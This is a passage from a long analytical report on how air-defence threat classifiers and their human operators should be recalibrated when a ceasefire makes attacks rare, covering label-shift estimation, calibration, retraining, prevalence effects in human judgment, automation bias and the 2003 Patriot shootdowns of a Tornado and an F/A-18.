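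Both estimators are unreliable when the threat is very rare. Chance alone typically moves the number of alarms in 4,000 tracks by about six. With 47 alarms, the formula gives one attacker in 540 tracks, and with 34 it gives a negative number. Lipton and colleagues replace negative values with zero, and the EM procedure also ends at zero in such a case. But a base rate of zero turns every corrected score into zero, so the battery would never fire unless an operator set a minimum base rate. Reducing the typical error to half the true base rate would take about 730,000 tracks, even if the false-alarm rate were known exactly. If wartime tests had put the false-alarm rate at 0.9% when it was really 1%, the 41 alarms would give an estimate of one attacker in 750 tracks.

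### Results of recent tests

*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* compares these estimators on two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 (photographs of ten kinds of object) and MNIST (handwritten digits). For each degree of shift, the researchers drew 50 test sets with randomly altered class mixes. They also tested a new method that first counts the classes among the classifier's most confident predictions. It then goes through the less certain images one at a time, correcting each image's score with the running count and adding the resulting label to that count.

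The table shows the error, in thousandths, in the estimated ratio of new to old class share for the most extreme shift in the main comparison.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Counting predicted labels | 50.1 | 12.0 |
| Confusion matrix (a refined version), raw scores | 5.3 | 2.6 |
| EM, raw scores | 14.1 | 3.0 |
| EM, calibrated scores | 0.89 | 0.32 |
| Incremental method, calibrated scores | 0.78 | 0.30 |

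On CIFAR-10, calibrating the scores before running the EM procedure reduced the procedure's error to about one-sixteenth. A team would do better with EM or the newer method if it has calibrated its classifier, and with the confusion matrix if it never has.

The methods rank in the same order on text data. In *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) estimated the share of Amazon product reviews that were positive. When that share changed by about 80 percentage points between training and test, estimates from counting predicted labels were off by 36 points on average, while those from the EM procedure were off by three to five.

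Large, visible shifts like these are easier to handle than a ceasefire. The error measure in the table also gives little weight to mistakes about rare classes. In the battery example, overestimating the hostile share tenfold would score less than 0.1 on that scale, better than any result in the table. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, tested methods for label shift on ten datasets with samples of 250 objects, too few to represent a share of one in 4,000. *Class-Conditioned Gaussian Mixture Modeling for Imbalanced Time Series Quantification* (2026) warns that in biomedical data recorded over time, classifiers easily miss rare events or give them miscalibrated scores. Radar data have a similar structure, because attackers tend to arrive together in one raid after days without any.

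Moreo's main result is a proof that a perfect solution to any one of three problems would also solve the other two. The problems are calibrating scores for new data, estimating the new base rate, and predicting the classifier's accuracy on that data. This gives researchers reason to adapt methods from one problem to another, and the adapted methods were often competitive in Moreo's tests. The proof also means that an army that cannot estimate the threat rate in a truce cannot reliably tell from unlabelled tracks how accurate its classifier has become.

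A good estimate doesn't guarantee better decisions either. In tests of the incremental method, correcting the classifier with the estimated rates raised accuracy slightly under the most extreme shift, but it lowered average recall, the share of each class that the classifier finds, by a significant margin. Under milder shifts, accuracy barely changed. Recall fell because the correction lowers the scores of rare classes, so the classifier identifies them less often. In a truce, attackers are the rare class, so the correction can make a battery miss more of them. A battery can limit that loss by setting its threshold according to how much harm each kind of mistake would do, instead of choosing the most probable class, but it will then mistake more non-attackers for attackers.

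### What the ranking of tracks reveals

With two classes, the odds correction multiplies every track's odds by the same number, so the tracks stay in the same order of suspicion. The usual measure of ranking quality is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen hostile track scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Because this compares one track from each class, it doesn't depend on how common the classes are. Tasche shows formally that correcting for label shift leaves the AUC unchanged. If the AUC in the truce differs from the wartime figure by more than chance can explain, something other than the base rate has changed.

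A medical competition shows both a change in how common the target is and a loss of ability to detect it. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes how teams tried to detect early cancer in images of the oesophagus, scored on about one diseased image per hundred healthy ones. One team's system had an AUC of 0.832 in one evaluation and 0.820 in another, but the share of correct alarms rose from 1.5% to 16.3%, probably because diseased images were roughly ten times as common in the second. Another team's AUC fell from 0.946 in its own cross-validation to 0.771 on a separate set of images, which a different disease rate could not have caused. The team blamed differences between hospitals and imaging conditions, and its own tests may also have been too favourable. At the setting that caught 90% of cancers, only 1.1%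 of the system's alarms were correct, hardly better than picking images at random.

A stable AUC doesn't prove that nothing else has changed, because two changes can cancel out, and measuring the AUC requires labelled attackers from the truce. Lipton and colleagues describe a check that needs no new labels. Engineers reweight the wartime recordings to match the estimated new class mix, then compare them statistically with the new traffic. If the truce brings a cluster of slow, low flights that no reweighting of the wartime data can reproduce, the label-shift assumption has failed. The check can't identify the cause, and González and colleagues know of no general way to do so reliably.

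### Why a ceasefire breaks the label-shift assumption

No published study has measured how the appearance of each class changes around a weapon when a truce begins, but there are good reasons to expect large changes, starting with air traffic. When a government closes its airspace to civilian flights, the harmless tracks in the recordings are mostly friendly military aircraft, the army's own drones and birds. An estimator can scale up a class that was rare in those recordings but not one that was absent, because dividing the new share by the old share would mean dividing by zero. Recordings from before the war or from a neighbouring country can supply examples of airliners, but not of monitors' quadcopters or aid flights on new routes.

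These newcomers bias the estimators. Suppose the battery's classifier flags 3% of harmless traffic as hostile during the truce, up from 1% during the war. The confusion-matrix formula still subtracts 1% and counts the extra alarms as attackers, so it estimates one attacker in 46 tracks when the true rate is one in 4,000. The software would then show the crew a 68% probability that an alarm is an attack, when the correct figure is 0.8%. If the returning traffic is instead easier to recognise and the false-alarm rate falls to 0.1%, the formula gives a negative estimate and the software reports no threat.

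González and colleagues found the same kind of failure in an experiment. They trained classifiers on reviews of electronics and tested them on reviews of books, with half the reviews positive in both sets. The EM procedure misjudged the share of positive reviews by 20 percentage points on average, while averaging the uncorrected scores gave an error of 6.5 points. The correction increased the error because it treated a change in vocabulary as a change in the base rate.

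Splitting the broad class "harmless" into airliners, aid flights, monitors' drones and friendly jets can help. González and colleagues give the example of plankton, which biologists count in a few broad groups that each contain several species. If one species blooms, the group as a whole looks different, but each species looks the same as before, so label shift would hold if the species were estimated separately. For a battery, finer classes can also change which track is judged more likely to be an attacker. Suppose one track has wartime scores of 50% attacker and 50% airliner, and another has 40% attacker and 60% friendly jet. If airliners become a hundred times more common relative to attackers and friendly jets do not, the chance of an attack falls to 1% for the first track and stays at 40% for the second. This works only if the classifier has learned to recognise each kind of aircraft.

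Finer classes don't help when the same object takes on a new meaning. A transport aircraft from the other side may now carry prisoners home under the truce, but it looks exactly as it did when it was a target. Machine-learning researchers call this concept shift, and González and colleagues knew of no estimator designed for it. Someone has to give the system the new rule, through fresh labels or data such as an approved flight list.

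People also behave differently during a ceasefire. Farmers cross fields where only soldiers used to walk, and crowds gather at aid points. A classifier that learned to recognize harmless movement from data on evacuated villages was trained on few examples like these.

An army that wants to spy or attack during a truce has a reason to imitate peaceful traffic. It can, for example, send its drones along the aid corridor at the speed of an aid flight. If this disguise cuts the share of hostile drones that the system detects from 95% to 50%, the confusion-matrix estimate of the threat falls by about half, even if the number of hostile drones stays the same.

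The wartime labels may be wrong. A crew that shot down a harmless object at night and never found the wreckage may have recorded a successful interception. If this happened with half the battery's false alarms, its measured false-alarm rate would be 0.5% instead of 1%, and the same 41 alarms in the truce would suggest one attacker in 180. Better mathematics can't correct these errors from the records alone, so investigators would have to check the records against wreckage, flight logs and missing-aircraft reports.

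### Refitting the calibration on new labels

Labels from the truce can show how often tracks with a given score are hostile during the truce, which wartime data cannot. The simplest way to use them is to leave the classifier unchanged and learn a new mapping from its scores to probabilities. In one common method, engineers sort labelled tracks by score, divide them into groups of equal size and replace each score with the share of hostile tracks in its group.

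In *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers*, Sun, Song and Hero (2023) compared recalibration methods in a simulation where the share of positives fell from 50% to 10%. They had 1,000 labelled examples from before the change and 100 from after it. Refitting on the old examples alone gave a total error of 0.019, correcting only for the new base rate gave 0.026, and refitting on the new examples alone gave 0.051. Calibrating the scores on the old examples and then correcting them for the new base rate reduced the error to 0.0034. Refitting on the new examples alone gave the largest error because 100 examples filled only a few groups, so objects with very different scores received the same probability.

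The combined method did so well partly because the simulation obeyed label shift exactly. It used the new labels only to count the classes, so it would not have detected a change in either class's appearance. Refitting on new data alone would detect such a change, but it had the largest error. An army that doubts the label-shift assumption therefore needs far more labels than one that accepts it.

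Most of those labels would be of harmless tracks. If one track in 4,000 is hostile, a random sample of 100 has a 97.5% chance of containing no attacker, in which case every group would show a hostile share of zero. Harmless tracks are plentiful and often easy to label, since an airliner files a flight plan, answers IFF and lands at an airport. A practical compromise is to measure the false-alarm rate again on truce traffic and keep the wartime catch rate, supplementing it with test flights of captured or copied drones. This would remove one of the estimators' largest sources of error, but it would not reveal new disguises, because test pilots can fly only the ones they have thought of.

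### Retraining and the loss of wartime skill

If the classifier wasn't trained on examples of a monitor's quadcopter, recalibrating its scores won't enable it to tell one from an enemy drone. Engineers then have to fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on new data, or train it again from the start. Lipton and colleagues propose keeping the old examples and reweighting each class to match the new mix. For deep neural networks, new examples matter more than reweighting old ones. Earlier research cited in the incremental-update paper found that reweighting has little effect on these networks because the influence of the weights fades as training goes on.

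The cancer-detection competition shows how hard it is to train on a rare class. Jaspers and colleagues supplied 2,937 healthy images but only 158 diseased ones. Teams repeated the rare images, blended them with others, gave them extra weight and averaged as many as 40 models. In their own cross-validation, two teams reached a precision of about 24–25% while catching 90% of cancers. On the organisers' separate images, three other teams reported a precision between 1% and 1.5%. The teams used different methods, so these results aren't directly comparable, but the gap is a reason to distrust figures that a developer obtains by reusing training data.

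Jaspers and colleagues point to an alternative that none of the 11 final teams tried, in which a system learns only normal traffic and flags whatever departs from it. This suits a truce because there is plenty of harmless traffic to learn from. But in the first weeks hardly any traffic is normal yet, and an unusual flight may be harmless, such as an air ambulance.

Retraining can also erase what the system learned in the war, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A neural network stores its knowledge of attackers and airliners in the same numerical weights. If engineers train it for weeks on traffic with almost no attackers, the training adjusts those weights to suit the new examples, and the network can get worse at recognising attacks without anyone noticing. No army has published a test of forgetting in a military classifier, so it is unknown how severe the loss would be.

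Engineers can reduce the risk by mixing wartime examples into every round of training, or by limiting what the training can change. Several competition teams limited the changes, though for other reasons. One froze most of its network and trained only the final classification layers. Another used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. However, if the frozen part never learned the features that distinguish an aid drone from an attack drone, the small trainable part may be unable to compensate.

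Retraining is also risky when the old system supplies the labels. If an army collects truce recordings and lets the wartime classifier label them, the new model will learn to repeat that classifier's mistakes. Automated retraining in the field, such as Russia's Mushtra-E offers, makes this easier to do by accident.

Replacing the model avoids both the forgetting and the inherited expectation. The replacement may be a classifier trained on peacetime traffic or a short list of written rules an inspector can read. But it has no track record at that location, the crew has no experience of its errors, and a peacetime classifier's training data may not include any attacks. The army would have to run the replacement alongside the old model for some time before relying on it in a battery that may have to fight again within the hour.

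### Policies with no score to correct

Every method so far assumes that the system produces a score, but a system trained by reinforcement learning may not. In this kind of training, a program tries actions in a simulator, receives rewards and penalties, and gradually learns a policy, a rule that maps sensor data directly to actions. No public account describes any of the systems discussed earlier as choosing its targets this way, but reinforcement learning is an active approach to controlling drones.

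A policy of this kind can act as if attacks are likely without containing an estimate of their probability. Its behavior reflects both how often attackers appeared in the simulator and the penalties for missing an attack or hitting something harmless. It may fire 95% of the time in some situation because threats were common in training or because the designers penalized misses heavily, so the firing rate can't be read as a 95% chance of a threat. The odds formula can't be applied because there are no prior odds to divide out.

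To retrain the policy for a truce, engineers would have to guess what traffic it will encounter and what penalties to set for its errors. A quicker safeguard is to place a separate, calibrated classifier between the policy and the weapon, and block any shot that scores below a threshold. This restricts only part of the policy's wartime behaviour, because the policy may still steer the aircraft, turn the radar and decide when to request permission to fire.

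### Switching back if the fighting resumes

A changed threshold is easy to reverse because the crew can just enter the old number. Refitted calibration is nearly as easy to reverse. One competition team's calibration step added two parameters to a network of 23.5 million, so a system could store one pair for war and another for the truce. Low-rank additions can be removed in the same way. Full retraining can be reversed only if somebody has kept the old weights and the software and sensor settings they depend on.

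Knowing when to switch back is harder. Software can keep re-estimating the threat rate, but Lipton and colleagues note a trade-off in choosing how far back to look. A longer period gives a steadier estimate but relies on older data. Suppose the battery sees 4,000 tracks a week, and one night 50 attack drones arrive within an hour. The weekly estimate rises to only about 1.3%, which implies that an alarm is 55% likely to be real. About two-thirds of the tracks during that hour are hostile, so the correct figure is above 99%. An estimator that used only the last hour of data would react in time, but an enemy could exploit it by releasing a few dozen cheap balloons that set off alarms. The estimated threat rate would rise, and the battery would then treat every ambiguous aircraft, including an airliner, as more likely to be hostile.

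For sudden changes, Lipton and colleagues suggest correcting a classifier only when there is evidence that a shift has occurred. A battery could do this with two prepared configurations and a named commander who chooses between them. The software would warn when traffic no longer fits the current configuration, and the commander could weigh the warning against intelligence that radar can't provide. The wartime configuration would still need updating during a truce, because after a year the enemy may have new drones and the city may have new air routes.

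## Experiments on people and machines when threats become rare

In many air-defence and counter-drone systems, a person decides whether to fire after an alarm, so recalibrating the software corrects only part of the system. Operators have their own threshold for what counts as a threat, and it can shift when threats become rare, even without new orders. In the field, this shift is hard to separate from the effects of new rules, new traffic and tiredness, but in a laboratory, psychologists can change only the share of threats. In some of their experiments, people start to see threats in things they had earlier passed as harmless, while in others they miss threats they would earlier have caught.

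### Seeing threats in neutral faces

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed computer-generated faces to 48 Harvard students. Each face appeared for half a second, and the student pressed a key for "threat" or "no threat". The faces came from a series of 60 that earlier raters had judged to run from not very threatening to very threatening. In the first 200 of 800 trials, half the faces came from the threatening end. That share then fell in steps to 6% for half of the students and stayed at 50% for the others.

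By the last 200 trials, students who saw fewer threatening faces had become more likely to call a given face a threat, while the other students judged the same faces as they had at the start. Levari and colleagues call this tendency to widen a category as its members become scarce "prevalence-induced concept change". They also found it when 84 students reviewed proposals for experiments and the share of unethical ones fell from a third to about 4%, and when students picked out blue dots from a mix of blues and purples.

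In the dot experiments, researchers tested several remedies that an army might try in a truce. Warning students that blue dots would become rarer did not prevent the shift, and neither did asking them to judge consistently. When the researchers also offered $10 to the five most consistent students, the shift was about 30% smaller on the scale of their statistical model. A sudden drop in blue dots from 50% to 6% had the same effect as a gradual one, which matters because a ceasefire can begin overnight. When blue dots became more common instead, students called fewer borderline dots blue.

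These results show that the students' standard moved, but not how many mistakes that caused, because a computer-generated face, unlike a radar track, has no true threat level beyond what raters said about it. The students also had nothing to lose by calling a face a threat. Even the low rate of 6% is far above one attacker in 4,000 tracks.

### Missing rare targets

Vision researchers had already found the opposite. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for targets in artificial X-ray images of luggage. Cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Psychologists call this rise in misses the low-prevalence effect.

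There are two ways to miss more targets: seeing them less well, or demanding more evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory separates them with two numbers, sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c):

**d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)**

**c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]**

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means the person tells targets from harmless objects more easily. A higher c means the person needs stronger evidence before reporting a target, which produces more misses and fewer false alarms.

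*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. Each compared a condition in which targets were rare (1–30% of trials) with one in which they appeared about half the time. When targets were rare, people's criterion (how much evidence they needed before reporting a target) rose by 1.8 standard deviations on average, a very large shift. Their sensitivity (how well they could tell whether a target was present) did not reliably change.

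Up to a point, they were right to. Bayes' rule also calls for stronger evidence when threats are rare, and in the standard model of signal detection, with two bell curves of equal width, the best criterion follows from the firing rule given earlier:

**best c = ln[(harmless ÷ hostile) × (F ÷ M)] ÷ d′**

If half the images contain a target and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion for an observer with a d′ of 2.5 is 0, and the observer misses 11% of targets. If only 2% of images contain a target, the best criterion rises to 1.56, and the observer misses 62%. If targets are still at 2% but a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion is 0.64, and the observer misses 27%. Caruso and colleagues report that in many experiments misses rise from about 10% to 30–40% when targets become rare. This rise therefore doesn't prove carelessness, since the people in these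 experiments may simply have been trying to make as few mistakes as possible. Whether it is too large depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

Threat rates in a truce may be lower than almost any tested in this research. Most of the pooled studies used target rates of 2–5%, and few went below 1%. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes one exception, a screening game with 78 illegal items. Thirty of them appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players spotted those only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. The rare and common items were different objects, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. Even 0.15% is six times the rate of one in 4,000.

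Professional experience doesn't seem to protect people from missing rare targets. Radiologists, airport screeners and drivers watching for road hazards all miss targets more often when they are rare, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices in the size of the shift.

The effect doesn't always appear. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports that even novices missed rare lesions no more often than common ones, perhaps because the task was fairly easy. The average of 1.8 is also probably too high. Small studies reported the largest shifts, which suggests that journals published striking results more readily. More than half of roughly 140 eligible comparisons also lacked usable data. But the range Caruso and colleagues predict for future studies lies entirely on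 the side of a stricter criterion, so the direction of the shift is more certain than its size.

Scientific American's *Tumors and concealed weapons beware* notes that people report many more false positives when they search for common targets. A crew that has spent months under bombardment therefore probably begins the truce with a low threshold for judging something a threat.

### Why the results point in opposite directions

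Levari and Wolfe later worked together on an experiment that produced both effects in the same people. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) analysed the judgements of 51 people recruited online. Each person sorted dots into blue and not blue in two runs of 600 trials, and in both runs the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10% after trial 200. People were told whether they were right after every answer in one run but got no feedback in the other.

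Once blue dots became rare, people who received feedback called fewer dots blue, as in Wolfe's experiments, while people who received none called more dots blue, as in Levari's. Sensitivity hardly changed in either case.

Lyu and colleagues attribute the difference to what people can keep track of. Without feedback, people know only their own answers, so someone who notices a long run of "not blue" may suspect that their standard has become too strict and relax it. With feedback, people can see their mistakes, and when targets are rare most mistakes are false alarms, so the natural response is to become stricter. For example, if one dot in ten is blue and a person misjudges 10% of the blue dots and 10% of the others, false alarms outnumber misses nine to one.

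Earlier training also matters. In a second experiment, 48 people judged whether shapes were rounded or bumpy. Those who began without feedback widened the rarer category, but those who did the run with feedback first did not. The feedback-first group seem to have kept the stricter standard they had just learned.

The kind of task matters as well as feedback. In visual search, people become stricter even without feedback, though by about one standard deviation less than with it. They also tend to stop searching sooner when they rarely find anything, which adds misses unrelated to how they judge a borderline object. Some misses in fast tasks may come from pressing the "no target" key out of habit, but Lyu and colleagues note that this has not worked as a general explanation.

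Widening has been harder to reproduce in practical tasks. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on road hazards and cancerous blood cells in which people became stricter only when they received feedback, and their standard did not reliably move in either direction without it. Fingerprint examiners showed the same pattern, and a study of skin lesions found only weak widening. FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change*, an entry in the open-science group's list of studies to replicate, still calls for collaborators on a new test of the 2018 work. The evidence that people miss rare threats is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they start to see harmless things as threats.

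### What a crew finds out about its decisions

None of these experiments used an air-defence crew, but they suggest that the most useful question to ask about such a crew is how often its operators learn whether they were right.

An operator watching airliners return after a ceasefire gets feedback on nearly every track, because the aircraft lands where its flight plan says it will. After a few thousand harmless flights, the operator will probably become stricter about what counts as a threat and may be slow to recognise an attack. A checkpoint guard judging whether an approaching man looks threatening gets much less feedback, because if he turns the man away, nobody finds out whether the man was harmless. The guard's situation is closer to the face experiment, so his idea of a threat could plausibly widen during the same truce, which could make him too quick to react.

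The timing of feedback may also matter. Caruso and colleagues found that summaries given after a block of trials had no reliable effect on the criterion, unlike feedback after every trial. A daily debriefing is closer to a summary, so it might do little to change how a crew judges the next track. But all six estimates for summaries came from one publication, which is too little evidence to base plans on.

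Keeping operators alert to rare targets has proved difficult. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including slowing people down and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that helped was to place short bursts with common targets and feedback among long stretches with few targets and no feedback. This also increased false alarms, because it made people more willing to report a target but no better at telling targets from non-targets. In a mammography experiment that Caruso and colleagues describe, feedback that exaggerated people's misses made them too ready to report cancer.

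A battery could copy the bursts by running simulated raids between quiet watches. During the war, the extra false alarms might be acceptable. In a truce, a drill that leaves the crew expecting a raid could be dangerous when the next real track is an air ambulance, so commanders would need to know how long the effect lasts. They might consider a second operator instead. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found, according to its subtitle, that inserting test cases into the workload did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

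### Advice from an automated aid

Crews usually judge a track with software that recommends an answer, which the operator can accept or reject. Automation bias means relying on such advice more than its accuracy justifies. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, rejecting advice that one would do better to follow.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested both in 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They completed five practice rounds and then ten test rounds. In each test round they had seven or ten seconds to look at an aircraft whose distinguishing features were partly or wholly hidden. In most of these rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their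 answer. The researchers randomised whether the recommendation was right.

Participants changed their answer 23% of the time when they had the chance. Describing the AI as extensively tested, instead of still in testing, raised that figure by only about 1.7 percentage points, while making the picture harder raised it by about 3.5. The predicted rate of changing an answer on the AI's advice rose from 20% for people with the least background in AI to a peak of 25%, then fell to 16% for those with the most. But the task was hard, and participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, barely better than guessing.

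Soldiers may behave differently. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer by eye, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%. When the researchers counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as practice scores, the figures were 8.3% and 18.2%.

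The paper suggests that military education may explain the gap, but acknowledges that this is unproven. The cadets were also much better at the task, with 77% correct in practice against 52%, and they took the survey three years later, after AI tools had become far more common. The statistical adjustment reduces the problem of differing skill but can't remove the problem of differing dates.

Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5% of the time, against 4.6%). Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. In this task, however, the description did not predict whether the advice was right, because the researchers had randomised that separately. A truce could create a similar problem. A classifier with an excellent wartime test record deserves less trust once most of its alarms are false, and officers who have learned to respect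 test records might be slower than others to doubt it.

Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. Operators may therefore ignore a threat score even after engineers recalibrate it correctly. The experiment did not test the form of automation bias that might matter most in a truce, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm. Neither study varied how common enemy aircraft were, so they don't show how people's response to advice changes when threats become rare.

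Aids that help soldiers tell friend from foe also vary in reliability. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* examined how this affects an infantryman's decision to fire at friendly or enemy targets under time pressure, but the test included only twelve soldiers. One possible way to correct operators' reliance on an aid is to tell them how reliable it is.

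The right figure depends on the base rate of hostile aircraft. Suppose an aid such as IFF can recognise friends but answers "unknown" for every hostile aircraft and for 5% of harmless ones. If one aircraft in five is hostile, "unknown" means an enemy 83% of the time. If one in 4,000 is hostile, it means an enemy 0.5% of the time. An instructor who taught a crew the 83% figure during the war would have been right, but that figure would be badly wrong once the truce began, so the crew needs the new one on the first day of the truce.

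### A fixed classifier with a shifting operator

When threats become rare, an operator who reviews a classifier's alarms may become stricter or more suspicious. The combined system can then behave differently even though the classifier's software and threshold haven't changed.

The table shows this calculation for the hypothetical classifier, which catches 95% of attackers and flags 1% of harmless tracks. A single operator with a d′ of 2.5 reviews every alarm, and the battery fires only if the operator agrees. One of the 4,000 tracks is hostile.

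| Operator's criterion | Chance that the battery fires on the attacker | Harmless tracks it fires on |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged since the war (c = 0) | 85% | 4.2 |
| Stricter, as in the search experiments (c = 0.9) | 60% | 0.6 |
| Looser, as in the face experiment (c = −0.4) | 90% | 7.9 |

The unchanged operator is already dangerous in a truce, shooting down about four harmless tracks for each attacker. A stricter operator avoids most of those errors, so some of the low-prevalence effect helps a ceasefire, but the battery then lets through 40% of attackers instead of 15%.

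The table assumes that the operator's mistakes are independent of the classifier's. But both often rely on the same radar return, so if one misidentifies an aid flight, the other is likely to as well, and a second opinion may remove fewer false alarms than these figures suggest. People don't allow for this well. In an experiment with professional radiologists, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they had seen themselves. Their performance did improve when they had information about the patient that the AI lacked. For a battery crew, the equivalent would be a flight plan or a call to air traffic control, which can show that a track is harmless when both the software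 and the operator have misidentified it from the radar.

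## Investigations of air-defence shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Both times the software classified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and the operators had little other information to check this against. Patriot used written rules rather than machine learning, and the war was only weeks old, so the losses can't show how a learned classifier behaves in a truce. But friendly aircraft outnumbered enemy missiles by thousands to one, and a battery may face a similar ratio once a ceasefire begins.

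### The Tornado

Patriot has an automatic mode and a semi-automatic one, in which it fires only when an operator authorises the shot. Its task in 2003 was to stop ballistic missiles. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, reported that the batteries had no assigned role against aircraft. They could, however, defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

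In the early hours of 23 March, the Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq when a Patriot crew saw a symbol indicating an anti-radiation missile flying straight at them. The system queried the track by IFF and got no reply, and the crew fired. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports the RAF board of inquiry's finding that a series of failures led to the shootdown.

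The rules for classifying missiles were very broad. Engineers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a jet coming in to land met the criteria. The board thought the rules should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The software therefore contained a wrong assumption about the threat, although nobody had trained it on war data.

The Tornado's IFF had also failed without its crew knowing, probably because of a power fault that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The encrypted mode had worked when ground crew tested it before the engines started. The board concluded that a reply in that mode would have prevented the shot. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted this as another cause, although a power failure might have disabled that mode too.

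The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The board thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF set if they had had a fuller picture of the air traffic. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training covered generic threats rather than Iraq's weapons or how to recognise false alarms.

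According to the Ministry of Defence, the crew had about a minute to decide, and if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review by the psychologist who led the Army's study of the losses, puts the time for the same decision at less than ten seconds. The two figures may measure different intervals.

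US Central Command's inquiry attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's IFF failure and found that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). British and American investigators shared their evidence, but the British also faulted Patriot's software, training and rules of engagement, and the coalition's flight routes and instructions to aircrew.

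### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, Patriot units put their launchers on standby, so a battery could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley (2017) writes in *Patriot Wars* that commanders apparently wanted a second look before each shot. An army might well take the same precaution on the first day of a truce, but in Iraq it failed within two weeks.

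On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile. Hawley says there was no missile and attributes the track to electromagnetic interference. The officer directing the battle at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, which the officer either did not know or had forgotten, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker searched for a ballistic missile and detected the F/A-18 instead.

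Central Command's summary, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), gives a different account, in which one battery mistook the jet itself for a missile and alerted the headquarters. A second battery, nearer the front, then made the same mistake. Operators became "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile", and the headquarters ordered two missiles launched. Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted, but Hawley reports that an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer who gave the order.

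The disagreement about the track affects how to recalibrate. If the radar mistook a jet for a missile, counting the aircraft in the sky gives a usable base rate. But if interference created a track where there was no object, the harmless tracks include false ones that don't appear in flight schedules. The second battery's report would also have been weaker evidence than it seemed if the same interference or classification rules had misled both crews.

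### Two wrong shots among 41,000 sorties

In 30 days the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board based the 4,000-to-1 ratio mentioned earlier on these counts. It judged that eight of the nine interceptions were successful and that the ninth probably was. Hawley adds the two friendly aircraft that US units shot down, for a total of 11 US engagements, 18% of them fratricides. US Patriots shot down only one target identified as an anti-radiation missile during the war, and it was the misidentified Tornado.

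The batteries and their crews wrongly fired on one in every 20,500 friendly sorties, which is a low error rate. In terms of the odds rule, their combined likelihood ratio was roughly 20,500, far better than the 95 of the hypothetical classifier used earlier. Nearly one shot in five still hit a friendly aircraft, because there were so many friendly sorties. To bring that share down to 1% in the same traffic, they could have fired on only one friendly sortie in about 450,000. If Iraq had launched nothing and the crews had made the same two mistakes, every shot would have hit a friendly aircraft.

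These figures are rough. Two events out of 11 are compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from about 2% to 50%. The ratio also counts sorties rather than tracks. With some 60 Patriot units in the field, the Defense Science Board estimated that there were millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. The count of nine Iraqi missiles leaves out another six that Patriot crews did not engage because of where they were going to land, a Central Command spokesperson said in Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. Including those brings the ratio to about 2,700 to one.

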